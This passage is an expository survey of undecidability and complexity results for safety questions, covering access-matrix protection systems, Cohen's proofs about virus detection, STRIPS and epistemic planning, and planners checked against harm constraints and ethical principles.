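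These lower bounds have now lost their support, but as Fortnow points out, the consequences of a false hypothesis may still be true. A faster checker for these programs might exist, but someone would have to find it. The new algorithm doesn't speed up every NP problem. For example, translating the travelling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds enough variables to cancel the gain.

The new algorithm also makes no difference to checking in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from OpenAI's paper that the version with the best running time is still an exhaustive search for any formula with fewer than 2<sup>131,071</sup> variables and conditions, and no computer could store a formula that large.

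Researchers may be able to rebuild some of the lost bounds on weaker assumptions. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch suggests assuming that for some *c* between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2 to the power *n*<sup>*c*</sup> steps. The new algorithm is too slow to contradict this. Gasarch also reports that Anthropic had refuted two other popular hardness assumptions by very small margins. One was that finding three numbers that add up to 0 in a list of *n* numbers takes about *n*<sup>2</sup> steps, but an algorithm now does it in about *n*<sup>1.9992</sup>.

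The time-hierarchy theorem and Pérez-Acle's bound still hold, because their proofs assume nothing about 3-SAT. The plan *d* runs whatever checker someone proposes, so the bound would hold even if the checker had a fast algorithm for every NP problem.

The refutation does matter when the administrator doesn't know what data a plan will receive and asks whether *any* input could make it leak within *T* steps. Trying every input can take a number of runs exponential in *T*. Fortnow reports Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that, for a standard kind of Turing machine, the new algorithm answers such questions in less than exponential time, but only slightly less.

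A much faster method for unknown inputs would exist if P equalled NP, which remains an open question. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that researchers have regarded the conjecture as a "warmup" for P versus NP since the late 1970s. A proof that P ≠ NP would also prove that P ≠ PSPACE, which would mean that no checker can always deal quickly with plans that have *m* bits of memory.

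## Undecidable safety in access control and virus detection (from 1976)

An operating system keeps a record of who may read, change or run each file, and people change that record whenever they share a file. An administrator might want to know whether a stranger could ever gain permission to read the payroll file. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can always answer such questions, even if every command that changes the record is a short list of steps without loops. Eight years later, Fred Cohen used a similar argument to show that no program can recognise every computer virus.

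### The access matrix

Harrison and colleagues represented the record as a table, the *access matrix*. Each row belongs to a *subject*, such as a program running for a particular user, and each column to an *object*, such as a file. The cell where a row and column meet lists the subject's *rights* over the object, such as "read" or "own". Subjects also count as objects, so a subject can have rights over another subject or over itself.

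Six primitives change the matrix:

- enter a right into a cell
- delete a right from a cell
- create a subject
- create an object
- destroy a subject
- destroy an object

Users can't apply these primitives directly. Each system has a finite list of *commands*, and a user runs one by naming the subjects and objects it applies to. The command tests whether certain cells contain certain rights, but it can't test whether a right is absent. If all the required rights are present, it carries out a fixed sequence of primitives. Otherwise it does nothing. Harrison and colleagues kept the commands this simple because they wanted to model protection without building in a general-purpose computer.

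Their first example has three kinds of command. CREATE makes a new file and enters "own" for the subject that made it. CONFER tests whether a subject owns a file and, if so, enters "read", "write" or "execute" for another subject. REMOVE makes the same test and deletes one of those rights. Suppose there are two subjects, Sam and Joe, and no files. Sam creates files called Code and Data, then gives Joe the right to execute Code and read Data. After these four commands, the matrix looks like this:

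| | Sam | Joe | Code | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sam** | | | own | own |
| **Joe** | | | execute | read |

Joe can't give anyone else access to Data, because CONFER requires ownership and no command makes anyone the owner of an existing file. For this system, we can determine this just by reading the list of commands.

### The safety question

A command *leaks* a right if it adds the right to a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is *safe* for a right if no sequence of commands leaks that right. Safety is a reachability question because it concerns every plan users could build from the commands.

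A leak in this sense may be harmless. Sam leaked "read" by deliberately sharing Data with Joe. To find out whether this is risky, Harrison and colleagues suggest adding Joe's new right to the matrix, removing Sam and any other trusted subjects, and then asking whether "read" can leak further. Purdue University's *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model Revisited*, a lecture on the paper, objects that removing trusted subjects also removes some possible attacks. The model doesn't record who runs a command, so it can't distinguish Sam's own actions from those of someone who exploits Sam's rights.

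The definition also counts temporary leaks. If a command enters "read" and deletes it in the next step, it has still leaked the right, because a real program could copy the file in between.

### Turning the matrix into a Turing machine

The proof builds a protection system that simulates any Turing machine. Every symbol and state of the machine becomes a right, and every square of tape that the machine has visited becomes a subject. Each subject has its square's symbol as a right over itself, and the subject for the scanned square also has the machine's current state. Each subject owns the next one, which keeps the squares in order, and the last has a right called "end".

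Suppose the tape reads W, X, Y, Z and the machine is in state *q*, scanning the second square.

| | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Square 1** | W | own | | |
| **Square 2** | | X, *q* | own | |
| **Square 3** | | | Y | own |
| **Square 4** | | | | Z, end |

Suppose the machine's table has the rule "in state *q* on symbol X, print Y, move left and go to state *p*". The matching command takes two subjects. It tests whether the first owns the second and the second has the rights *q* and X over itself. If so, it deletes *q* and X, enters Y in their place, and enters *p* in the first subject's cell. Square 1 then contains W and *p*, and square 2 contains Y.

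A rule that moves right needs two commands, one for squares that already have a neighbour on the right and one for the square marked "end". The second command creates a new subject, gives it the blank symbol and the new state, and moves the "end" mark to it.

The matrix always contains exactly one state, so at most one command can succeed at any time, and users can only move the simulated machine forward. If *f* is a halting state, the right *f* leaks exactly when the machine reaches that state. An algorithm for deciding safety would therefore solve the halting problem.

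As with harmful plans, an algorithm can confirm that any unsafe matrix is unsafe, but no algorithm can confirm that every safe matrix is safe. Designing a separate algorithm for each list of commands would not help, because safety is undecidable even for a single fixed list that simulates a universal machine, where only the starting matrix varies.

The commands contain no loops, but users can run them as often as they like, which provides the repetition. The tests for rights provide choice, and creating subjects provides unlimited storage.

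### Which restrictions make safety decidable

Without the two create primitives, the matrix can't grow, so it has finitely many possible contents and safety is decidable. But with four rights, 10 subjects and 20 objects, each of the 800 possible entries is either present or absent, which allows about 7 × 10<sup>240</sup> matrices. Harrison and colleagues proved that this version of the problem is among the hardest in PSPACE. They concluded that the limit on the number of files in every real computer doesn't make safety easy to decide.

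The Purdue lecture and *Decidability* (2014), a set of course slides, list results for several other restrictions.

| Restriction on the commands | Is safety decidable? |
|---|---|
| None | No |
| No creating | Yes |
| Only one primitive in each command | Yes |
| No deleting or destroying | No |
| No deleting or destroying, at most two tests in each command | No |
| No deleting or destroying, at most one test in each command | Yes |
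| No destroying, at most one test in each command | Yes |

Safety is undecidable even for systems that can only add rights. These systems can't erase symbols as a Turing machine does, so the proof uses a different problem, which Emil Post introduced. Given a set of dominoes, each with a string of letters on the top and bottom, and an unlimited supply of each kind, the problem is to decide whether you can lay some of them in a row so that the top and bottom spell the same thing. With *a* over *ab* and *bc* over *c*, you can, because the two in that order spell *abc* on both lines. No algorithm can decide this for every set of dominoes. Laying out a row never requires erasing anything, so a system that only adds rights can represent the search.

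Safety is decidable for systems with only one primitive in each command because such a command can't both create an object and enter a right to it. A new subject therefore starts with no connection to its creator, and one new subject is as useful as any number. In the example with four rights, 10 subjects and 20 objects, Harrison and colleagues' formula implies that if a leak is possible, some sequence of at most 925 commands produces one.

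For any fixed list of such commands, a fast algorithm can decide safety, but when the list is part of the input, deciding whether a right can leak is NP-complete. For example, the matrix might record who knows whom, and a single command with *k* names might test whether all *k* people know one another. The command can leak a right only if the matrix contains such a group, and deciding whether it does is a standard NP-complete problem.

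But the restriction excludes most useful systems. Even CREATE in the example with Sam and Joe breaks it, because it makes a file and also enters "own".

### The take-grant model

The *take-grant model* has a fixed set of rules instead of letting each system define its own commands. If Ann has the right "take" over Bob, she can copy any of Bob's rights. If she has "grant" over Bob, she can give him a copy of any right she has. Subjects can also give up rights and create new objects, with any rights they like over them. O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, reports that Anita Jones, Richard Lipton and Lawrence Snyder presented this model in 1976, and that an algorithm can decide safety in it in time proportional to the system's size.

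In the simplest case, everyone in the starting system is a subject and all of them may cooperate. Ann can then gain the right to read the payroll file exactly when a chain of "take" and "grant" rights connects Ann to someone who already has it. The direction of each link doesn't matter. Suppose Bob can read the file and has "take" over Ann, but Ann has no rights over Bob. Ann can still get the right in four steps:

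1. Ann creates a folder and has "take" and "grant" over it.
2. Bob takes from Ann the right to grant things to the folder.
3. Bob grants the folder the right to read the payroll file.
4. Ann takes that right from the folder.

If no chain connects two groups of people at the start, none ever will. "Take" and "grant" copy rights only between subjects and objects that a chain already connects, and a new object is connected only to its creator. The rules preserve this separation, much as AND and OR gates preserve monotonicity. An algorithm can decide safety by following the links outward from Ann, using each one once. This works even though people can create any number of objects, one of the features that make safety undecidable in the general model.

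### Errors in the 1976 paper

In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li (2013) reported two errors in the paper by Harrison and colleagues. Several popular textbooks had reproduced one of the errors.

That error is in the proof about commands with a single primitive. Under Harrison and colleagues' definition of a leak, deleting a right can help to cause one. They reasoned that it never could, since commands test only for the presence of rights. Suppose a system has one subject, which has the right *r* over itself, and two commands, one to enter *r* and one to delete it. At the start, no command can leak *r*, because the only cell already contains it. After someone deletes *r*, entering it again counts as a leak.

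Tripunitara and Li corrected the proof by working through the ways deleting or destroying something can contribute to a shortest leak. The result still holds, but with a higher limit on the number of commands. In the example above, the limit rises from 925 to 1,140.

The other error concerns the more specific question of whether a right to one particular object can leak. Harrison and colleagues tried to translate this into the general question by putting a special mark on the object and adding a command that detects when anyone gains the right to a marked object. The translation fails in several cases, such as when someone destroys the object and creates it again, which removes the mark. Even a correct translation in this direction wouldn't have shown that the specific question is undecidable. Tripunitara and Li instead translated the general question into the specific one. Answering the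 specific question for each existing object and for one that does not exist yet would answer the general question. One new object is enough because new objects differ only in name. Since the general question is undecidable, the specific one is too.

Tripunitara and Li also proposed a simpler definition, in which a system is unsafe if a right can appear in a cell that did not contain it at the start. Losing a right and regaining it no longer makes a system unsafe, and neither does gaining a right that disappears before the command ends. They argue that this is probably what Harrison and colleagues meant. Under this definition, the original argument about deletion is correct. Safety is still undecidable, because the simulated Turing machine never deletes the right *f* and enters it again. The undecidability proof needed only a small repair, for machines that start in the halting state.

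### What the result means for real systems

Harrison and colleagues wrote that their theorem "should not dampen the spirits of those working on operating systems verification". They compared it with a result about the grammars that define programming languages. A grammar is ambiguous if some text can be read in two ways, and no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous. However, there is a standard test that ambiguous grammars never pass. A grammar that fails may still be unambiguous, but most programming languages have a grammar that passes. Harrison and colleagues hoped to find a similar test for protection systems, but the only class they could handle, in which each command contains one primitive operation, was too restricted to be realistic.

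The Purdue lecture criticises a 1988 claim that the theorem makes safety undecidable for *discretionary access control*, in which owners decide who can use their files. The theorem covers systems with any list of commands, but a real system has one particular list, and researchers have found efficient algorithms for some well-known discretionary schemes. The lecture also quotes the security researcher Dorothy Denning, who recalled in 1999 that "nobody was quite sure what any of this really meant" for real systems.

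A designer can also prevent leaks without predicting them. *The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005) notes that a system can recognise a leak just before it happens. Suppose a written policy states which rights each subject may have over each object, and the primitive that enters rights checks this policy before adding one. No other primitive adds rights, so if the starting matrix complies with the policy, every later one will too. The answer to the reachability question is then no for any list of commands. However, the administrator has to decide in advance who may have access to what, and no algorithm can always predict whether the check will ever block a command.

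### Cohen's argument about viruses

Virus detection is a plan-checking question, because a scanner has to judge the program it is given. In *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), a virus is any program that can infect others, which means changing them so that they contain a copy of the virus, whether exact or altered. The forbidden action is therefore infection, whatever else the program does. Cohen had already published the main argument in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984).

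Cohen's argument adapts the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, replacing looping with infection. For any proposed checker, he describes a program that runs the checker on the program's own text and infects another program only if the output is "not a virus", so the checker is wrong either way. The result also follows from Rice's theorem. Cohen used the same method to show that no checker can always tell whether two altered copies of a virus do the same thing. Each copy runs the checker on the pair. If the checker finds them equivalent, one prints 1 and the other prints 0; otherwise, neither prints anything.

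Cohen used the example of a compiler to argue that a checker could not do better by watching what a program does. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself counts as a virus under the definition, but it compiles that version only when someone gives it the right input. To predict whether the compiler will infect anything, the checker has to examine the input, which leads back to the original problem. The argument is weaker against a monitor that stops each attempt to modify another program, because the monitor doesn't have to predict anything. However, it needs a rule for which modifications to allow, since compilers make them for good reasons.

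Cohen also considered how to make infection impossible. A virus can spread through a whole system if users can share information and pass on what they receive, and the system can run that information as a program. Removing any one of these conditions limits the spread. For example, if users can only display files, no file can infect another. But a fixed set of operations doesn't prevent infection if one of them runs programs. A virus can't infect an interpreter for the language BASIC if the interpreter's own code never changes, but a BASIC program can still infect other BASIC programs. Cohen concluded that complete isolation was the only policy known to be safe.

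### A virus that no checker detects perfectly

Cohen's theorem shows that every checker fails on some virus, and each checker may fail on a different one. Cohen believed that for each virus, some checker could detect it. One example virus writes 1234567 on the first line of every program it infects, so a checker can look for that line. An attacker can get past this checker by changing the number to 123456, but then another checker can look for the new number.

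In 2000, David Chess and Steve White proved that this belief was wrong for viruses that change as they spread. They treated a virus as a set of programs, each of which can eventually produce all the others. 3OHA's *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (2024) explains their example, a virus called W. Each copy of W has a fixed part that runs a replaceable part on the copy's own text. The program exits if the result is "true", but if it is "false", the program puts a random program in the replaceable part and spreads. In the simplest copy, the replaceable part always returns "false".

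Any checker C that is supposed to recognise W will either give the wrong answer or never finish when it checks the version whose replaceable part is C itself. If C returns "true", meaning that this program is a copy of W, the program exits without spreading, so it isn't a virus. If C returns "false", the program spreads and is a copy of W.

Every checker fails on some version of the same virus, even if its developers have a copy of W to study. They can still catch every copy by rejecting all programs that contain the fixed part. This filter is sound, but it also rejects harmless programs, such as the version containing a checker that returns "true". Blocking such programs would barely affect users. The random step is also very unlikely to produce a working copy of a particular checker, although an attacker could insert one deliberately.

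Researchers have since proved that other tasks in malware analysis are undecidable. Selcuk, Orhan and Batur review several, including detecting programs that unpack hidden code as they run and finding behaviour that only certain conditions trigger.

Cohen suggested looking for suspicious behaviour that is easy to compute, and accepting both false alarms and missed viruses. For example, a system could record which users have affected each file and report anyone whose influence spreads unusually fast. An attacker who knew the threshold could write a virus that stayed below it, but the virus would then spread more slowly.

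## Planning operators that can simulate a computer (from 1987)

An automated planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, such as the moves a robot needs to stack blocks. If the goal is a forbidden state, the reachability question is whether a plan exists, and any plan the planner finds is a way to break the rule. Planning researchers have worked out in detail which kinds of action make this question undecidable, and how much time or memory answering it takes when it is decidable.

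### STRIPS operators

Most of these results use a notation named after STRIPS, a planner from 1971. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian (1995), in *Complexity, decidability and undecidability results for domain-independent planning*, give a simplified version. A state is a set of facts, and any fact outside the set is false. Each primitive is an *operator* with three lists. Its *preconditions* must hold before a plan can use it, its *deletions* are facts it makes false, and its *additions* are facts it makes true. For example, this operator makes a robot hand lift block *x* off block *y*:

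| List | UNSTACK(*x*, *y*) |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | *x* is on *y*; nothing is on *x*; the hand is empty |
| Deletions | The same three facts |
| Additions | The hand is holding *x*; nothing is on *y* |

Since *x* and *y* are variables, one operator covers every pair of blocks.

The *plan-existence problem* is to decide whether any sequence of operators from a given list leads from a given starting state to a goal. Checking a proposed sequence is easy because it is a straight-line plan. Finding one that works is harder because operators can interfere with each other. *Planning for Conjunctive Goals* (Chapman, 1985) describes a classic case. Blocks A and B are on the table and C is on A. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. If the robot starts by putting B on C, A is stuck under both. If it moves C away and puts A on B, it can't move B without taking A off. The robot has to move C to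 the table, then B onto C, then A onto B.

### A Turing machine made of operators

Each rule in a Turing machine's table can become a set of operators, one for each square of the tape, as Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, points out. Take a machine that adds 1 to a binary number. It starts at the last digit in a state called "carry" and has two rules:

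- In state "carry" on a 1, print 0, move left and stay in "carry".
- In state "carry" on a 0, print 1 and halt.

For square 3, the rule for a 1 becomes this operator:

| List | Carry at square 3 |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The machine is at square 3 in state "carry"; square 3 contains 1 |
| Deletions | The same two facts |
| Additions | Square 3 contains 0; the machine is at square 2 in state "carry" |

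If the tape starts as 011, which is 3 in binary, the operators change the facts like this:

| Operator | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 1 | 1 | "carry" at square 3 |
| Carry at square 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | "carry" at square 2 |
| Carry at square 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | "carry" at square 1 |
| Finish at square 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | halted |

The tape now contains 100, which is 4 in binary. At most one operator is usable at any time, so every plan has to follow the machine's steps. So a plan that reaches "halted" exists exactly when the machine halts without running off the tape. The translation stays small even for large machines. A machine with 100 rules and 1,000 squares needs at most 100,000 operators, although its tape can hold 2<sup>1,000</sup> different strings of 0s and 1s.

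Plan existence is decidable here because the number of squares is fixed. It can be undecidable only if plans can refer to an unlimited number of squares.

### Why new objects matter

Chapman reduced earlier planners to a precise algorithm called TWEAK and proved that it eventually finds a plan whenever one exists. In work published as a journal article in 1987, Chapman also proved that planning is undecidable, so TWEAK must sometimes search forever when there is no plan.

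One of Chapman's two undecidability proofs gives every tape square its own name and uses an infinite starting state that lists each square's neighbours and records that nearly all squares are blank. Chapman recognised that this made the result weaker than it looked, and asked whether planning might be decidable with a finite starting state.

Chapman's other proof has a finite starting state and uses operators that add to and subtract from two counters. Chapman described these as actions whose "effects are a function of their input situation". Several researchers took this to mean operators with *conditional effects*, which do different things in different states. Erol, Nau and Subrahmanian admit to having made the same mistake in a longer version of their paper, *Complexity, Decidability and Undecidability Results for Domain-Independent Planning* (1991). Conditional effects don't change whether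 planning is decidable, because several ordinary operators can replace each conditional one. The proof depends on *function symbols*, which build new names out of old ones. For example, from the name 0 and the function symbol "next", an operator can build next(0), next(next(0)) and so on without end.

Erol and colleagues proved that with function symbols, plan existence is undecidable even if operators never delete anything and have at most one precondition each. Their proof shows that planning without deletions is essentially the same as logic programming, in which a program consists of rules for deriving new facts from known ones. A two-counter machine gives a more direct way to see the result. Let "reached(5, *x*, *y*)" mean that at some point the machine was about to carry out instruction 5 with *x* and *y* in its counters. Its instructions then become operators like these:

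| Instruction 5 | Precondition | Addition |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to the first counter | reached(5, *x*, *y*) | reached(6, next(*x*), *y*) |
| Subtract 1 from the first counter if it is not 0 | reached(5, next(*x*), *y*) | reached(6, *x*, *y*) |
| Jump to 9 if the first counter is 0 | reached(5, 0, *y*) | reached(9, 0, *y*) |

These operators don't need to delete any facts, because it stays true that the machine once reached an earlier point. Each operator needs only one precondition, because each fact describes the machine's whole state. A plan for reaching the halting instruction exists exactly when the machine halts, and no algorithm can decide, for every two-counter machine, whether it halts.

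Planning is decidable when there are no function symbols and finitely many objects, because there are only finitely many states to search. Chapman had asked about the intermediate case, with infinitely many names but a finite starting state and no function symbols. Erol and colleagues showed that planning in this case is undecidable if operators can delete facts or require a fact to be false, and decidable if they can do neither.

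The reason is that an operator that can only test for true facts cannot require a new object. Suppose a plan puts data in a previously unmentioned file. If no operator can require that file to be unused, the plan would work just as well with an existing file, so the planner can ignore the spare names. But an operator with the precondition "file *x* is not in use" needs a new file each time it is applied, and a growing set of files can serve as a growing tape.

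Erol and colleagues found that planning with function symbols is decidable for any goal if operators never delete facts or test for false ones, and if the kinds of fact form levels, with each operator adding only facts from a higher level than its preconditions. In an office, for example, "submitted" might lead to "reviewed" and "reviewed" to "approved", but never back again. We can test whether the facts form levels by drawing an arrow from each kind of fact to those it can lead to and looking for a loop, which takes time proportional to the length of the description. The counter machine fails the test because one "reached" fact leads to another.

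Plans in ordinary business software often create new objects. Hoffmann, Bertoli and colleagues (2014), in *Message-Based Web Service Composition, Integrity Constraints, and Planning under Uncertainty*, consider travel services in which each booking creates a ticket that later steps can use. To solve some of these problems with standard planners, they choose a limited set of possible new objects in advance. In their general model, the planner may have incomplete information about the starting state, and background rules such as "every train ticket is a ticket" can give actions further effects. Even testing whether a given sequence of actions is a plan is then NP-hard.

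### The cost of planning when it is decidable

With finitely many objects and no function symbols, how hard planning is depends on what the operators can do. Researchers describe this difficulty using the classes of questions in the table below, where a "power" means a fixed power of the problem's length *n*, such as *n*<sup>3</sup>. If an algorithm is allowed to guess, it outputs yes if at least one sequence of guesses leads to yes.

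| Class | What an algorithm may use |
|---|---|
| NLOGSPACE | Memory proportional to log *n*, with guessing |
| P | Time up to a power |
| NP | Time up to a power, with guessing |
| PSPACE | Memory up to a power |
| EXPTIME | Time up to 2 raised to a power |
| NEXPTIME | Time up to 2 raised to a power, with guessing |
| EXPSPACE | Memory up to 2 raised to a power |

Each class contains all those above it. *Computational Complexity of Planning* (Helmert and Röger, 2024) notes that allowing guesses would not enlarge PSPACE. The hierarchy theorems imply that P is smaller than EXPTIME, NP than NEXPTIME, and PSPACE than EXPSPACE. But nobody has proved that any class in the table is smaller than the one directly below it. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and is as hard as anything in it.

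Erol and colleagues used some of Bylander's results to work out how hard it is to decide whether a plan exists under each combination of restrictions. "Plain facts" have no variables, like the facts about the three-square tape.

| Restriction on operators | Plain facts | Variables, any list of operators | Variables, one fixed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | PSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete | In PSPACE |
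| No deletions | NP-complete | NEXPTIME-complete | In NP |
| No deletions, no tests for false facts | In P | EXPTIME-complete | In P |
| The same, with at most one precondition | NLOGSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete | In NLOGSPACE |

If operators are unrestricted, a plan may have to use the same one many times. Suppose operator A adds the facts *p* and *q*, and operator B needs *p*, adds *r* and deletes *q*. To make all three facts true, a plan has to use A, then B, then A again to restore *q*. In larger problems the shortest plan can be exponentially long. If operators never delete facts, no plan needs to use the same operator twice on the same objects, so an algorithm can guess a fairly short plan and check it. If operators also never test for false facts, the order no longer matters. A planner can keep applying every usable operator until it reaches the goal or nothing new appears. If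 each operator has one precondition, the planner can instead work backward from the goal, replacing each fact with the single fact needed to produce it.

Planning with variables takes more computation because a short description can refer to a huge number of facts. A relation between three things, such as "person *x* may do *y* to file *z*", gives a million possible facts if there are 100 objects. Adding another variable multiplies that number by 100. If the list of operators is fixed, the relations can't get any longer, so planning takes roughly as much computation as it does with plain facts. The office server has a fixed list, so if its rules fit this notation and new files can't appear, the reachability question is never harder than PSPACE. The easiest case is a fixed list of operators with plain facts, because there are only finitely many combinations of starting state and goal, and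 a planner can look up the answer in a table in constant time.

Deciding whether a plan exists can become easier or harder when the plan is limited to *k* steps. With variables and no restrictions on operators, the limit lowers the complexity from EXPSPACE-complete to NEXPTIME-complete, because it excludes the longest plans. Without variables, deletions or tests for false facts, the limit raises the complexity from P to NP-complete, because a planner can no longer apply every usable operator and has to find actions that help with several parts of the goal at once.

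### Bylander's results

Bylander proved that planning with plain facts is PSPACE-complete. The Turing-machine translation shows that it is at least that hard, and Bylander showed that it is no harder by giving a method that needs little memory. The method checks whether a plan of at most *N* steps leads from one state to another by trying every possible state as the midpoint, then checking each half in the same way with a limit of about *N*/2 steps. The two halves can reuse the same memory. With 100 facts there are 2<sup>100</sup> states, so the shortest plan has fewer than 2<sup>100</sup> steps and the method halves the step limit about 100 times. It stores only a few states for each halving, a few kilobytes in total, although it could run for longer than the age of the universe.

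Planning remains PSPACE-complete even if each operator has at most two preconditions, both of which require a fact to be true, and changes at most two facts. The same holds if each operator changes only one fact but can have any number of preconditions. Bylander concluded that only extremely severe restrictions guarantee a fast algorithm. For example, planning is in P if each operator changes one fact and tests only for true facts. In that case, if there is a plan, there is also one that makes all its additions before any deletions. A version of the blocks problem fits this description, because a robot can take every tower apart before building the ones it wants.

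Bylander conjectured that planning would be easier than PSPACE if each operator changed only one fact and had a fixed limit on preconditions. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that this is wrong for a limit of two preconditions, where planning is still PSPACE-complete. For a limit of one, it reports that the problem is at least as hard as any in NP, but that nobody knows whether it belongs to NP. It would if the length of the shortest plan never grew faster than a fixed power of the number of facts. Edelkamp and colleagues searched for the operators that make the shortest plan as long as possible, and proved that the maximum is 29 steps for five facts and 39 for six. The proof for six facts took about two weeks of computing.

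### Hierarchical planning

In *hierarchical planning*, a planner starts with a large task, such as organising a conference, and uses rules to split it into smaller tasks until only primitives remain. Erol and colleagues noted in 1995 that most practical planning systems worked this way, although there was little theory about them.

Bylander's results apply whether or not a planner uses a hierarchy to search for a STRIPS plan. But Kutluhan Erol, James Hendler and Dana Nau proved that plan existence becomes undecidable if the rules for splitting tasks also determine which plans are allowed, even with plain facts and no new objects. A rule may refer to its own task, so a task could become "do *a*, do this task again, then do *b*", which produces sequences such as *a*, *a*, *b*, *b*. The proof uses two tasks with different rules, and preconditions make them take turns performing matching actions.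 A plan exists exactly when both sets of rules can produce the same sequence, and no algorithm can always decide that. The number of facts never grows in this proof, but the list of remaining tasks can grow without limit, which provides the unlimited storage.

### Planning with knowledge

*Epistemic planning* covers goals and actions that involve what people or programs know. In the office, the forbidden state might be one where a competitor knows about a planned merger. A state has to include every situation that each agent considers possible, and this set can grow as agents communicate.

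Burigana, Felli and colleagues (2023), in *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning (Extended Version)*, use the example of two generals who must attack at the same time and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A sends General B word of an attack at dawn. If the message arrives, B knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows. B can send the messenger back with a reply, but won't know whether it arrived. Their model has two possible situations at the start, three after the message and four after the reply. Further messages add more levels of knowledge about knowledge, so a model with only two agents and a few facts can provide unlimited storage.

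Plan existence is undecidable for epistemic planning in general, so researchers have looked for restrictions that make it decidable, such as limiting what an action's preconditions can mention.

| Preconditions may mention | Can actions change facts as well as knowledge? | Is plan existence decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts only | Yes, if the changes depend only on facts | Yes |
| What agents know about facts | Yes | No |
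| What agents know about each other's knowledge | No | No |
| What agents know about facts | No | No |

*An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) settled the last row, previously an open question, by translating Post's domino problem into a planning problem. Each plan has two stages. In the first, each action adds a domino to a sequence by extending two chains of possible situations, one for the letters on top and one for those on the bottom. In the second, each action removes the last letter from both chains if the two letters match. The plan reaches its goal if it can remove every letter from both chains, so a plan exists exactly when some sequence of dominoes spells the same string on top and bottom.

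The proof works for two or more agents under any of the standard assumptions about their knowledge. With a single agent, the problem is decidable if the agent always knows what it doesn't know. Achilleos proved that the single-agent problem is undecidable for several weaker kinds of knowledge.

Burigana and colleagues instead restricted how agents' knowledge can combine. They require that if A knows that B knows something, then B also knows that A knows it. This limits the size of each state and makes planning decidable. The requirement suits teams whose members act in full view of one another, but not the two generals or anyone trying to keep a secret. They also studied a weaker form that applies only to longer chains of knowledge, under which planning is decidable for two agents but undecidable for three or more.

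### Planners that avoid harm

A planner can also check for harm while it builds a plan. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) imagine a program that is told to free some disk space and deletes irreplaceable files. To prevent this, they propose a constraint called *dont-disturb*, for which the user supplies a condition such as "every file is either on the disk or backed up on tape". If the condition holds for a particular file at the start, it must still hold for that file after every step of the plan.

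The constraint forbids only new violations. If a file was already missing, the planner doesn't have to restore it. A plan that does nothing therefore satisfies every such constraint, so any set of them is consistent. Weld and Etzioni point out that no algorithm can always tell whether a set of rules is consistent when the rules require conditions to be true outright.

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each constraint. This takes time proportional to the number of effects times the length of the constraint. If an effect might violate a constraint, the planner has four options. Suppose the action would delete a file called "paper", which has no backup.

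| Option | When it works | For the file "paper" |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | Fails, because the file existed |
| Confront | The effect happens only in some conditions, which the plan can avoid | Fails, because deleting always removes the file |
| Evade | Another step can keep the constraint true | Works if the plan copies the file to tape |
| Refuse | Always | The planner looks for another way to free space |

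If the planner can free space only by deleting files it can't back up, it should refuse the user's request. A second constraint, *restore*, requires the planner to clean up afterwards, for instance by recompressing files it had to open. Weld and Etzioni gave this constraint a lower priority, and a direct order overrides it.

This check is sound but can be incomplete. If the planner hasn't yet decided which file an action will affect, the check may report a conflict that could never occur. Weld and Etzioni accepted these false alarms because they believed removing them would take exponential time in the worst case. The constraints also don't guarantee that the search will finish, and can even make a planner search forever by ruling out the plans it would otherwise have found.

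The guarantee holds only if the planner knows everything relevant about the starting state, its actions always have the predicted effects, and nobody else changes anything. If a colleague erases the tape just before the program deletes "paper", the file is lost even though the plan passed every check. Weld and Etzioni considered having the program also prevent people from causing harm, but thought that "users would find vigilance extremely annoying".

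### Checking a finished plan against ethical principles

*Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) studies how to judge a complete plan by several ethical principles. Its model gives each action and each fact a number, negative if bad and positive if good. A harm is a fact with a negative number that is true when the plan ends. The plan is finite, the starting state is known, and outside events happen at times fixed in advance, so a checker can step through the plan and find every harm in the final state. It is harder to determine whether the plan *caused* a harm.

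Lindner and colleagues tested the principles on two well-known dilemmas. In one, a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. In the other, the only way to stop the tram is to push a man in front of it.

| Principle | A plan is acceptable if | Lever | Push | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | no action is bad in itself | Yes | No | In P |
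| Utilitarianism | no reachable final state has a higher total | Yes | Yes | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | leaving out steps would not avoid any of the harms | No | No | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's law | no other plan would avoid any of the harms | No | No | PSPACE-complete |
| No harm as a means | the goal does not depend on a harm | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | it passes the tests for deontology and harm as a means, has a good goal and does more good than harm | Yes | No | co-NP-complete |

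A question is in *co-NP* if every "no" answer has a certificate that is quick to check. For the do-no-harm principle, the certificate is a list of steps that the plan could have left out to avoid a harm. Finding such a list may mean trying every combination of steps, and a plan of 20 steps has about a million combinations. Checking a plan against utilitarianism or Asimov's law is harder, and as hard as planning itself, because it requires comparing the plan with every other possible plan.

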